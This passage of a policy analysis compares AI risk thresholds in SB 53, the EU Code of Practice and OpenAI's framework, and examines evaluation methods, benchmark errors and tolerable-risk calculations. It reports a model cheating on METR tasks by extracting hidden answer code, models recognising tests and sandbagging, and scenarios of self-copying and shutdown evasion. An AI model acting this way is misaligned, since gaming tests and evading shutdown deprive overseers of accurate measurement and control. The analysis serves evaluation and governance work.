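The texts also measure a model's contribution against different baselines. SB 53 excludes information that is already public, so its baseline moves as scientists publish. OpenAI's baseline stays at 2021, and the Code doesn't state one. Suppose a journal published a dangerous laboratory method in 2024 and a model now repeats it. Under SB 53, the information by itself creates no catastrophic risk, because it was already public. Under OpenAI's threshold, it probably counts as assistance, because a novice in 2021 could not have found it. Under the Code, the auditor would have to choose a baseline.

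SB 53 and OpenAI's threshold both largely exclude other AI models from the comparison. SB 53 disregards information available only from such models, and OpenAI uses a comparison year before capable chatbots were widely available. Without these exclusions, each developer could argue that its model adds nothing to what a competitor's model already offers, and the whole industry could pass a dangerous level without any company crossing a threshold.

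A model can meet the definition in one text without meeting the definition in another. A model that helps a novice make a known poison, in an amount that could kill ten people, might reach OpenAI's High level but would fall below the 50-casualty threshold in California's SB 53. A model useful only to trained virologists would not reach High for biology, because that threshold concerns novices. It could still pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 if its help were "expert-level", which probably means as good as an expert's.

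The Code's glossary has an example of more exact wording. It defines the outside attackers a company must protect its model against as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure, but no prior access to the company. The Code has no similar definition of the "malicious actors" who might want a biological weapon. A standard could describe one, for instance as a single person with a biology degree, six months and €50,000. Testers would then know whom to recruit and how long to give them, and could estimate the "barriers to entry".

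Someone still has to decide that a lone graduate is the right person to worry about and that a threefold increase is too much, but a committee would make that decision once, in public, and every auditor would apply it. European standard setters are reluctant to specify acceptable levels of risk, which would be an obstacle.

### Loss of control

Drafters have agreed least on how to word loss of control. The state laws describe it as a model evading control, while the Code describes it as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. OpenAI has no tracked category with this name. According to Axios, its "research" categories instead cover several related abilities, including a model's ability to conceal what it can do, evade safeguards, copy itself or prevent a shutdown.

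| Text | Phrase | Mark | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "evading the control" | Judgement | Whether a brief or accidental escape counts |
| Code | "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | Estimable | How many failures are compatible with "reliably" |
| Code | "misalignment with human intent or values" | Judgement | Whose intent and which values |
| OpenAI | Copying itself or preventing a shutdown | Estimable | Which safeguards and tools the test should include |

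An event can meet one of these definitions but not another. Suppose an operator tries to stop an AI agent that is managing a power company's network, but a programming error elsewhere blocks the command and the agent keeps working for six hours. The operator has lost the ability to shut it down, so the event meets the Code's definition, but it is doubtful that the model evaded anyone's control, since it did nothing to cause the delay. Now suppose the agent copies itself to another server, and the operator deletes both copies within a minute. The model evaded control, but the operator could still stop it. An auditor working only from the phrase "loss of control" could include either event and exclude the other.

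Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, treat loss of control as a matter of degree. This fits the two events better than a yes-or-no category. It would also suit a standard, which could define several degrees, each with an observable test, such as how long the model kept running after a valid stop command and whether any copy survived.

The shutdown part is the easiest to turn into a test. Testers could count successful shutdown drills as they would count the shuttle's encounters with pedestrians. But a model, unlike a pedestrian detector, might behave differently when it detects a test. The Code's glossary gives an example under "deception", in which a model detects that it is being evaluated and deliberately does worse.

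The European Commission requires signatories of the Code to define measurable tiers of model capabilities for each of the four specified risks. They may use other kinds of criteria only for risks outside those four. Signatories therefore need measurable tiers for loss of control, even though OpenAI reserves its tracked categories for areas with "mature evaluations" and has placed the abilities most closely related to loss of control elsewhere. A company can define a tier that looks measurable, but there may not yet be a reliable test for it.

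OpenAI's self-improvement threshold is also relevant because a model that speeds up AI research could make later models harder to control. The wording is specific, but outsiders would struggle to apply it. They would need to know how productive OpenAI's researchers were in 2024 and then estimate the effect of giving each of them a hypothetical assistant. OpenAI could supply records of its researchers' productivity, but the assistants' effect would remain an estimate.

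The state laws are easier to apply after something has gone wrong. Besides catastrophic risk, they define a "critical safety incident", which includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. A single injury is enough, and an investigator can observe it. An auditor could check whether a developer reported such an incident much more easily than whether it had correctly predicted a disaster. The laws don't define "loss of control" here either, so a developer and a regulator could still disagree about whether it caused a given injury.

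### Broad or narrow wording

The Code's wording is meant to last. One of its recitals, the introductory statements of principle, calls for interpreting the text according to its purpose so that the chapter stays "effective, relevant, and future-proof" despite the rapid development of AI. The case for such wording is strong for biological weapons. Today's tests are mostly designed around a person asking a model for help. If a future model could run an automated laboratory with almost no human involvement, a threshold about assistance to novices might no longer fit, but the Code's phrase about enabling attacks still would.

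Narrow thresholds can also encourage developers to aim just below them. If a standard listed 20 pathogens, a company could pass by training its model to refuse questions about those 20, even if the model still answered questions about others. An auditor could object to that model if the standard had a broader clause against lowering the barriers to biological attacks.

But an auditor is badly placed to interpret a text by its purpose. A court can hear both sides and give reasons, and a higher court can correct it. An auditor may have only a few days and a contract with the company it is examining, and the next auditor need not follow its reading. Broad wording may therefore remain applicable as technology changes but become less effective under commercial pressure, as companies learn which auditors regard a tenfold increase as immaterial. Developers can also fairly complain if they can't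 tell in advance what they must do, which was the substance of Hochul's objection to the first RAISE Act.

The EU could combine broad and specific wording by dividing it between law and standards, as it does for high-risk systems. The law or the Code would keep the phrase "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", while a standard would specify the type of attacker, the baseline, the stages of the attacker's work and how large an increase over the baseline counts as significant. Regulators could still rely on the broad duty if a new kind of danger appeared.

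The weakness of this plan is that standards take a long time to produce. Nearly three and a half years passed between the Commission's first request for AI standards and the first citation of one in the Official Journal, more than twice as long as the first version of OpenAI's categories lasted. A standard with detailed thresholds could be out of date by the time it is published. The Code's chairs suggested regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. A committee could also keep the definitions and the method in the main standard and put the figures, pathogens and attacker profiles in a separate document that is quicker to revise. Each version would need a date, so that an auditor knows which one applied when the developer released its model.

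## How a category becomes a measurement

Once a committee has settled the wording of a cyber category, including the attacker's budget and how much extra help counts as significant, testers still have to turn that wording into a result an auditor can check. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done much of this work for one kind of attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes how AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and had several models attack it. The scenario and threshold in this table are illustrative, and the rest follows AISI's test.

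| Step | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | Who does what to whom? | Criminals with a foothold in a company's network use a model to take it over |
| Capability | What must the model be able to do? | Carry out dozens of linked steps without human help |
| Task | What can testers safely run instead? | A simulated network with 32 steps from first look to full control |
| Elicitation | How hard do testers try to bring out the ability? | Explicit instructions, network access and up to 100 million tokens per run |
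| Human baseline | How hard is the task for people? | About 20 hours of work, by AISI's estimate |
| Score | What do testers count? | Completed runs, or the average number of steps |
| Threshold | Which result triggers further duties? | Completion in half of all runs |

A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, and the token budget limits how much the model can read and write during a run.

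At each step, testers replace something they can't observe with something they can, and a poor choice early on affects everything after it. Developers have the most freedom in choosing the scenario. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires scenarios for every systemic risk a developer identifies, but specifies only that their number and level of detail must be "appropriate". For harmful manipulation, one company could test whether a single message changes a voter's opinion, while another tests whether weeks of conversation can mislead a minister's adviser. The Code includes both kinds of target in this category, so neither scenario covers all of it. A standard could require every developer to test the same few scenarios.

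### Validity and reproducibility

The Code requires model evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", which its glossary divides into three parts. Internal validity means the result is as accurate as science allows in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means others can obtain consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

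The glossary suggests evidence for each part. For internal validity, the suggestions include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, repeated runs under varied conditions, and steps to keep test questions out of the training data. For external validity, a developer might document how the test environment differs from the real one. For reproducibility, the developer might have a third party repeat the test, or securely give the AI Office the code and data. The last option avoids publishing secret test questions, which would spoil them for future tests.

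These are only examples of what a developer "may" show. An auditor can't record a breach only because a developer ran a test ten times, and two auditors could disagree about whether ten was enough.

Other requirements are firmer. The developer's report to the AI Office must describe how it scored each relevant evaluation and elicited the model, and include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. The Code also gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate minimum for most evaluations. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before the model's release and reduced the scope of its assessment. An auditor can count the days, but would have to judge whether the smaller assessment was adequate.

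### Elicitation and the token budget

Testers elicit a model's full ability by improving its prompts, giving it tools, allowing it more computing time or training it further. The Code requires developers to do this at least as well as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario. Otherwise, a low score may reflect only the testers' lack of effort.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the token budget affects evaluation results. They ran six models on five benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) with larger budgets than evaluators typically use. They also reanalysed AISI's results from two cyber tests. The models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and in half the runs they received feedback on whether each answer was correct.

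| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
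| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models. Retries also raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam, by 25 points when the model learned whether it was right and by 9 points when it didn't. Testers should choose between these conditions based on the scenario, because a hacker usually finds out quickly whether a step has worked, while a novice growing cells may wait days.

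Testers also need a rule for when to stop raising the budget. McFadyen and colleagues consider a score nearly flat when it is rising by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. They estimate this rate from the last doubling of the budget:

rate = (score at full budget − score at half budget) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

If a score rose from 60% at 25 million tokens to 62% at 50 million, the rate would be 2 ÷ 0.301, or about 6.6 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and the testers would have stopped too early. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving by more than one point at 50 million tokens.

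A standard could tell testers to continue until the curve of performance against tokens used is nearly flat, or until the budget exceeds what the attacker in the scenario could afford. An auditor could check either condition from the records. But a flat curve shows only that more tokens no longer help with this set-up, and the model might still do better with better tools.

Thorough elicitation can conflict with comparing models over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI limits one set of hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens each to keep results comparable, and accepts that this understates what the models can do. Without the limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate its usual measure of progress. A standard would probably need one score at a fixed token limit for comparisons and another at a high limit for decisions about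 thresholds.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model can give excellent answers that a beginner can't use, so to find out how much it helps people, testers have to give it to some and not to others. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest public trial of this kind. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

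An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group they came from.

Four people with access to language models (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

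Under the hypothetical clause in the previous section, a threefold increase in a novice's success rate is significant. Both intervals lie entirely below three, so an auditor could conclude that these models did not reach the threshold under these conditions. If the threshold were twofold, both intervals would include it, and the auditor could not tell from this trial whether the models had reached it.

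The trial was too small because the tasks proved harder than expected. The researchers had planned for 19% of one group and 40% of the other to finish. At the rates observed, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%. That is more than three times as many people as took part, and each would need access to a laboratory for eight weeks.

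The result also depends on what the researchers count. Participants with language models had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps monitored. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual level of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. Analysts who chose their measure after seeing these results could report either a benefit or none. Hong and colleagues avoided this by registering their main measure before the trial began, and an auditor can verify the registration in minutes.

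Apart from its size, the trial has strong internal validity, but it only partly resembles a real attack. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and the participants practised separate tasks without combining them into one project. The results appeared six months after the trial ended, when the developers had already released newer models. Hong and colleagues advise against treating the results as an estimate of the worst case.

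Developers are unlikely to delay every release for a trial this long, so they will mostly rely on quicker tests, such as sets of biology questions. These tests call for caution, because models in the trial that did very well on such questions gave novices little measurable help in the laboratory. A standard could require an occasional trial to check whether the quick tests still predict what people can do with a model's help.

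### Ten attacks on a simulated network

Tests without human participants are easier to repeat, but long ones are still expensive, so testers often run them only a few times. AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of the ten attempts. AISI reported that a newer version later completed them in six out of ten.

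Suppose that a threshold applies when a model can complete the network in at least half of all runs. Three out of ten seems to be below it and six out of ten above it. But the observed share is only an estimate of the true completion rate. A common 95% interval, the Wilson interval, contains every rate p that satisfies

|observed share − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n),

where n is the number of runs. For three completions in ten, the interval is about 11% to 60%. For six in ten, it is about 31% to 83%. Both contain 50%, so neither result shows which side of the threshold the model is on. With ten runs, any result from two to eight completions would be undecided.

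More runs would narrow the interval. If the newer version kept completing 60% of its runs, testers would need almost 100 runs before the whole interval lay above 50%. At 100 million tokens each, those runs could use up to 10 billion tokens. If the older version kept completing 30%, about 25 runs would be enough to put its whole interval below the threshold.

The committee could also choose a score that better reflects how an attacker works. A criminal who can attack many similar companies doesn't need to succeed half the time, so the threshold could instead be a 50% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Even at a success rate of 11% per attempt, the bottom of the older version's interval, that chance would be 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 69%. The ten runs are therefore enough to show that the model has crossed this threshold, though they can't show whether it has crossed the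 first.

The two results are also weak evidence that the newer version is better at this task. Even if both versions had the same 45% chance of completing each run, a gap of at least three completions would occur in about a quarter of such comparisons. AISI has other evidence of improvement, since the newer version completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and the older one had never completed it. An auditor would need to know exactly which version the developer tested and whether the developer released that same version.

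All these intervals concern one simulated network, and another might be much easier or harder. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this problem in its report AI 800-3, which separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its "generalized accuracy" on the wider range of questions the benchmark represents. ExecutiveGov notes that the two can differ and need separate calculations. NIST demonstrated its statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks. The method can't help much with only one network, because it has to estimate how results vary between tasks.

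The simulated network is also an easier target than many real ones because it has no active defenders and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended companies once it has access to their networks, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. OpenAI's threshold for High cyber capability refers to "reasonably hardened targets", so completing The Last Ones would not be enough to show that a model had met that part of the threshold.

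### One model and three time horizons

In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. METR measures task length by how long a skilled person would need, so the score depends on human baselines.

These baselines are uncertain. AISI, which uses a similar measure for hacking, has timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few timings for those. Two laboratories could test the same model on the same tasks and report different horizons because one hired faster experts.

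METR also found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
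| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Even before that, only five of METR's 228 tasks took 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

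If a standard set the threshold at 24 hours, the model would be below it by the first method and above it by the other two. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still used other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The judgement may well be right, but an auditor couldn't derive it from the time horizon.

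A standard could define cheating and require testers to count it as failure, which would at least produce one figure. That rule has a drawback for dangerous capabilities, because a model that breaks into the scoring system has demonstrated a skill useful in a cyberattack. A better clause might require testers to fix the task, rerun it, and report the original attempts separately. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so testers should record both.

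### Faulty test questions

A test can give wrong results if its answer key contains errors, even when the attempts are honest and the scoring rules are clear. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the initial 350.

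Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 50 problems originally in the hardest tier and removed 7. If each of those 19 errors caused the scoring program to reject the right answer, a perfect model would have scored 62%. A developer could then have set a threshold of 70% that no model could reach, however capable.

FrontierMath's errors lay outside its testing procedure. Epoch AI publishes the prompt, the one-million-token limit, the time allowed for each calculation and the software version numbers. Another laboratory with access to the problems could have reproduced the test closely, including its errors, so a standard that covered only the procedure would have missed them.

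Software benchmarks have had similar trouble. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that this popular set of programming tasks was increasingly contaminated because models had seen parts of it in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading. Some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories.

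*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the full set that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. In some cases the tests accepted only the exact names the original programmers had used. Both audits found serious faults in the benchmark, but their counts differ, perhaps because "broken" covers more than "unsolvable". A standard would have to define a faulty item before it could limit how many a test may contain.

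Faulty items might also help explain why McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain on SWE-bench Pro from a larger token budget. A model can't solve an impossible task by working on it longer. An auditor who saw only the flat curve might conclude that testers had brought out the model's full ability.

### Models that recognise tests

A model can often detect a test because the situation looks artificial or resembles tests in its training data. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason substantially about the evaluation environment. Evaluators who spoke to NPR worry that models may change their behaviour to pass. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to test how models behave when they don't think anyone is watching.

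A model's recognition that it is being tested affects some results more than others. If the model completes a difficult attack without cheating, it has the ability, whether or not it detected the test. If it fails, it may lack the ability or may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests of how a model tends to behave, bad behaviour is informative, but good behaviour may occur only because the model detected the test.

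Running more tests doesn't solve the problem of a model that recognises tests and behaves well in them. By the formula for failure-free testing, 300 runs without a harmful action would support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the model acts harmfully in at most one case in 100. Suppose the model recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. Only the other 30 runs are informative, and they support a limit of one harmful case in ten. The testers usually won't know which 30 they are, so they would report a limit ten times lower than the evidence justifies.

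The Code requires developers to minimise the risk of deception during evaluations. It says evaluation teams should, as appropriate, have access to the model's written reasoning and internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Testers can search the reasoning for remarks about being in a test and compare those runs with the rest. A model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so these searches can give only a minimum figure for how often it does.

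METR considers it a positive sign that GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggests OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. If a future model showed far less of it, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to hide it. A simple pass mark is therefore difficult to use. An auditor could count the harmful actions in each set of transcripts, but would need to know about the model's training to tell whether a lower count was an improvement. Some researchers are less worried about current models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that they don't game their tasks for the sake of goals beyond the task itself.

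### What a standard could fix today

Public bodies have started to write down good practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft called AI 800-2, and states that consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. The draft recommends that evaluators first define what they want to measure and then choose benchmarks that measure it. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton, argues that evaluators should measure reliability as well as accuracy, including whether a model performs consistently when they repeat a task.

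NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document on automated evaluations in July. The document does not cover how to build an evaluation, interpret the results or probe a model's safeguards. It also leaves tests of AI agents to other documents, although many of its practices apply to those tests. It is therefore most useful for running and reporting a test that someone else has designed. For catastrophic-risk categories, much of the difficulty is in designing the test and interpreting its results.

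NIST is also setting up a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that process both images and text. If NIST extended it to dangerous capabilities, developers could not train their models on the test questions, but someone would still have to check that the reference answers were correct.

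NIST intends the practices in AI 800-2 for voluntary adoption, so a committee would have to rewrite them as requirements before an auditor could record a breach. The four cases suggest clauses the committee could write now.

| Part of the protocol | Possible clause | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Identify the exact version, and repeat the test if the released version differs | Whether a minor change justifies a full repeat |
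| Test items | Have independent experts check every answer and publish the error rate | Whether the items resemble the real harm |
| Elicitation | Record tools, prompts, budget, retries and feedback, and raise the budget until the score is nearly flat | Whether an attacker could find a better method |
| Human baseline | State who did each task, and which times are only estimates | Whether these people resemble those in the scenario |
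| Number of runs | Set a minimum, a method for the interval and a rule for intervals that contain the threshold | How much uncertainty is tolerable |
| Scoring | Register the main measure and the treatment of cheating in advance | Whether an unforeseen trick counts as cheating |
| Recognition of tests | Report how often the model mentions a test, and give results with and without those runs | How often it recognises a test without mentioning it |

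Two auditors could agree on whether a developer had followed the clauses in the middle column, but a developer could follow them all and still measure the wrong thing. For example, it could test whether a model can answer biology questions when the scenario depends on skill with a pipette. The standard could therefore also require a short written argument, like a safety case, that links the task to the harm and states what evidence would show that the link does not hold. For the biology questions, that evidence could be a trial in which novices did much better or worse than expected from the model's question scores.

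## How acceptable risk and required safeguards are set

Even with a flawless test, a developer still has to decide what score is too high and what to do about a model that reaches it. Regulators of older industries usually decide how much risk people should have to tolerate, then choose safeguards that keep risk within that limit. AI developers mostly start from a capability and seldom state how much risk they are accepting.

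### Tolerable risk in British industry

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. An activity in the unacceptable region normally has to stop or change, whatever its benefits. In the broadly acceptable region, HSE doesn't usually ask for more precautions. In the tolerable region between them, people put up with a risk for the sake of jobs, electricity or other benefits, provided that it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

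| Risk of death | Boundary | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | Unacceptable above | 1 in 1,000 |
| A member of the public | Unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any individual | Broadly acceptable below | 1 in a million |
| 50 or more people in one accident at a major industrial site | Intolerable above | 1 in 5,000 |

HSE treats these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite", because risks in most industries are well below them. In 1999–2000, for example, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work. The ALARP rule therefore has more practical effect than the limits.

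HSE traces the rule to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The judges weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it. HSE's since-withdrawn guidance for inspectors of major chemical sites, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, turns this into two questions for the operator: what more could you do, and why haven't you done it? The operator must adopt a reasonable measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

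Suppose a new gas detection system would cost £3 million and prevent half a death, on average, over the life of a plant. At the guidance's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death avoided, the benefit is £825,000, so the cost is 3.6 times the benefit. The guidance suggests that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit rises with the risk, from 1 to perhaps 10, but doesn't specify how. An inspector who applied a ratio of 2 would let the operator refuse the system, while one who applied a ratio of 5 would require it.

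Operators can't use such calculations to justify skipping basic precautions, because HSE expects established good practice as a minimum whatever the estimated risk. This part of the British approach would be easy to adapt for AI, since an auditor can check whether an agreed precaution is in place without knowing the probability of a disaster.

The limit on how often an accident may kill 50 people came from a political decision. Parliament discussed government reports on the danger from industrial plants at Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. California's SB 53 uses almost the same number of casualties but does not specify a frequency.

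A committee couldn't simply adopt Britain's frequency limit. HSE considers it directly applicable only to major industrial installations, and doubts that it suits even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Other regulators have chosen very different levels. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British body accepted a chance of one in a million a year for the transport of dangerous substances, while a Swiss office accepted only one in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels.

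### Measures 4.1 and 4.2 of the Code

Measure 4.1 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each developer to "describe and justify" how it will decide whether its model's systemic risks are acceptable. The Code does not set a tolerable frequency. For each risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not yet reached.

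A developer might set tiers for cyberattacks by what a model can take over in half of its attempts: an undefended network for tier 1, the network of a small company with basic defences for tier 2, and a bank's network for tier 3. A model in tier 2 would satisfy the rule about an unreached tier because it has not reached tier 3. The rule ensures that there is always a higher tier as models improve, but a developer could satisfy it with a top tier so extreme that no model would reach it for decades.

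The developer must also include a safety margin. Suppose a model takes over the simulated bank in 38% of attempts, below the 50% that defines tier 3. With a margin of ten percentage points it stays below the tier, but with a margin of 15 the developer has to treat it as having reached tier 3. The Code requires the margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users might get around. It says the margin must be "appropriate" but doesn't give a size.

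Under Measure 4.2, a developer may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable by its own criteria. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, it must take the necessary steps, which can include withholding the model, restricting access or recalling it. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

| Requirement | What an auditor can confirm | What the developer chooses |
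|---|---|---|
| Tiers defined by capability | Each tier describes an ability | Which abilities, and how many tiers |
| Measurable tiers | Each tier has a test and a score | Whether the test represents the harm |
| One unreached tier | The model's results fall short of it | How far above the model it is |
| Safety margin | The framework explains a margin, and the developer applied it | How large the margin is |
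| Rule against proceeding | A dated finding came before the release | Which risks count as acceptable |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but considers it critical that they choose in advance. Choosing in advance helps stop a company from accepting more risk just because it wants to release a particular model, but the protection is incomplete because Measure 1.3 lets developers update their frameworks if they record what they changed and why. A standard could fix this by holding each model to the tiers in force when its training began.

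The Code also requires the developer to forecast, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, with a heading for these timelines. Auditors can compare the forecasts with what happens. If a company gave each of four risks a 10% chance of passing its next tier within a year, and three did, the chance of three or more passing would have been about 1 in 270 if the four were independent. They probably aren't, since one new model can improve in all four areas, but an auditor would still have good reason to question the company's method.

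### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. It might require that releasing a model not raise the annual probability of an attack that kills 10,000 people by more than one in a million. The Code lets developers include risk estimates in their tiers, but requires them to define the tiers by capability. It separately requires developers to estimate each risk's probability and severity, and a word such as "moderate" can be enough.

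Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. These thresholds concern the harm that society cares about, while a dangerous capability may cause little harm if few people want to misuse it or if defences are good. Expressing risk as expected deaths and damage also lets a company compare categories. Otherwise, it could unknowingly accept a hundred times more risk from biology than from hacking. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk is acceptable.

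Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and a company that needs a low estimate can exploit the uncertainty to produce one. They therefore recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, are trying to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates risk by multiplying how often someone starts an attack, how likely the whole attack is to succeed, and how much harm it does. The paper criticises company frameworks for setting thresholds only for capabilities. A companion report on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025),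 adds that a company that doesn't measure risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it.

The companion report applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI on one of them, a ransomware attack on smaller companies, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine attacks. Current AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine attacks. For the ransomware attack, the human experts' estimates of the increase were sometimes more than ten times the language models'. The human experts also disagreed with each other, much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline.

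Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and publish them so that experts can see where they disagree. Catastrophic risks pose a further difficulty because the method probably underestimates the total when rare, extreme events account for much of the harm. They recommend modelling such events separately.

### A sample calculation for biological misuse

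Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how much AI could raise the risk that a lone attacker starts an epidemic. His model covers three groups of people. A simplified version for one of them, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics and enough money for the equipment, needs only three quantities:

added deaths per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × deaths per success.

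Righetti puts the group at about 20 million people and assumes that 0.03 in a million would try in a given year, which makes 0.6 attempts a year. Suppose AI raises the share who could make a virus in a laboratory from 1% to 11%. About a third of those would also get past the practical obstacles, such as screening by DNA suppliers and detection by the police, and a fifth of the resulting attacks would become epidemics. The added chance of success is therefore 0.10 × 0.33 × 0.20, or about 0.0067. With 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the result is

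0.6 × 0.0067 × 2,500,000 ≈ 10,000 added deaths per year.

This is an average. In most years nobody would die, but about once every 250 years there would be an additional epidemic.

| Term | Value | Righetti's rating of the evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 20 million | High | Statistics on education and wealth |
| Share who try each year | 0.03 in a million | Low | Experts disagree, and security agencies may hold private data |
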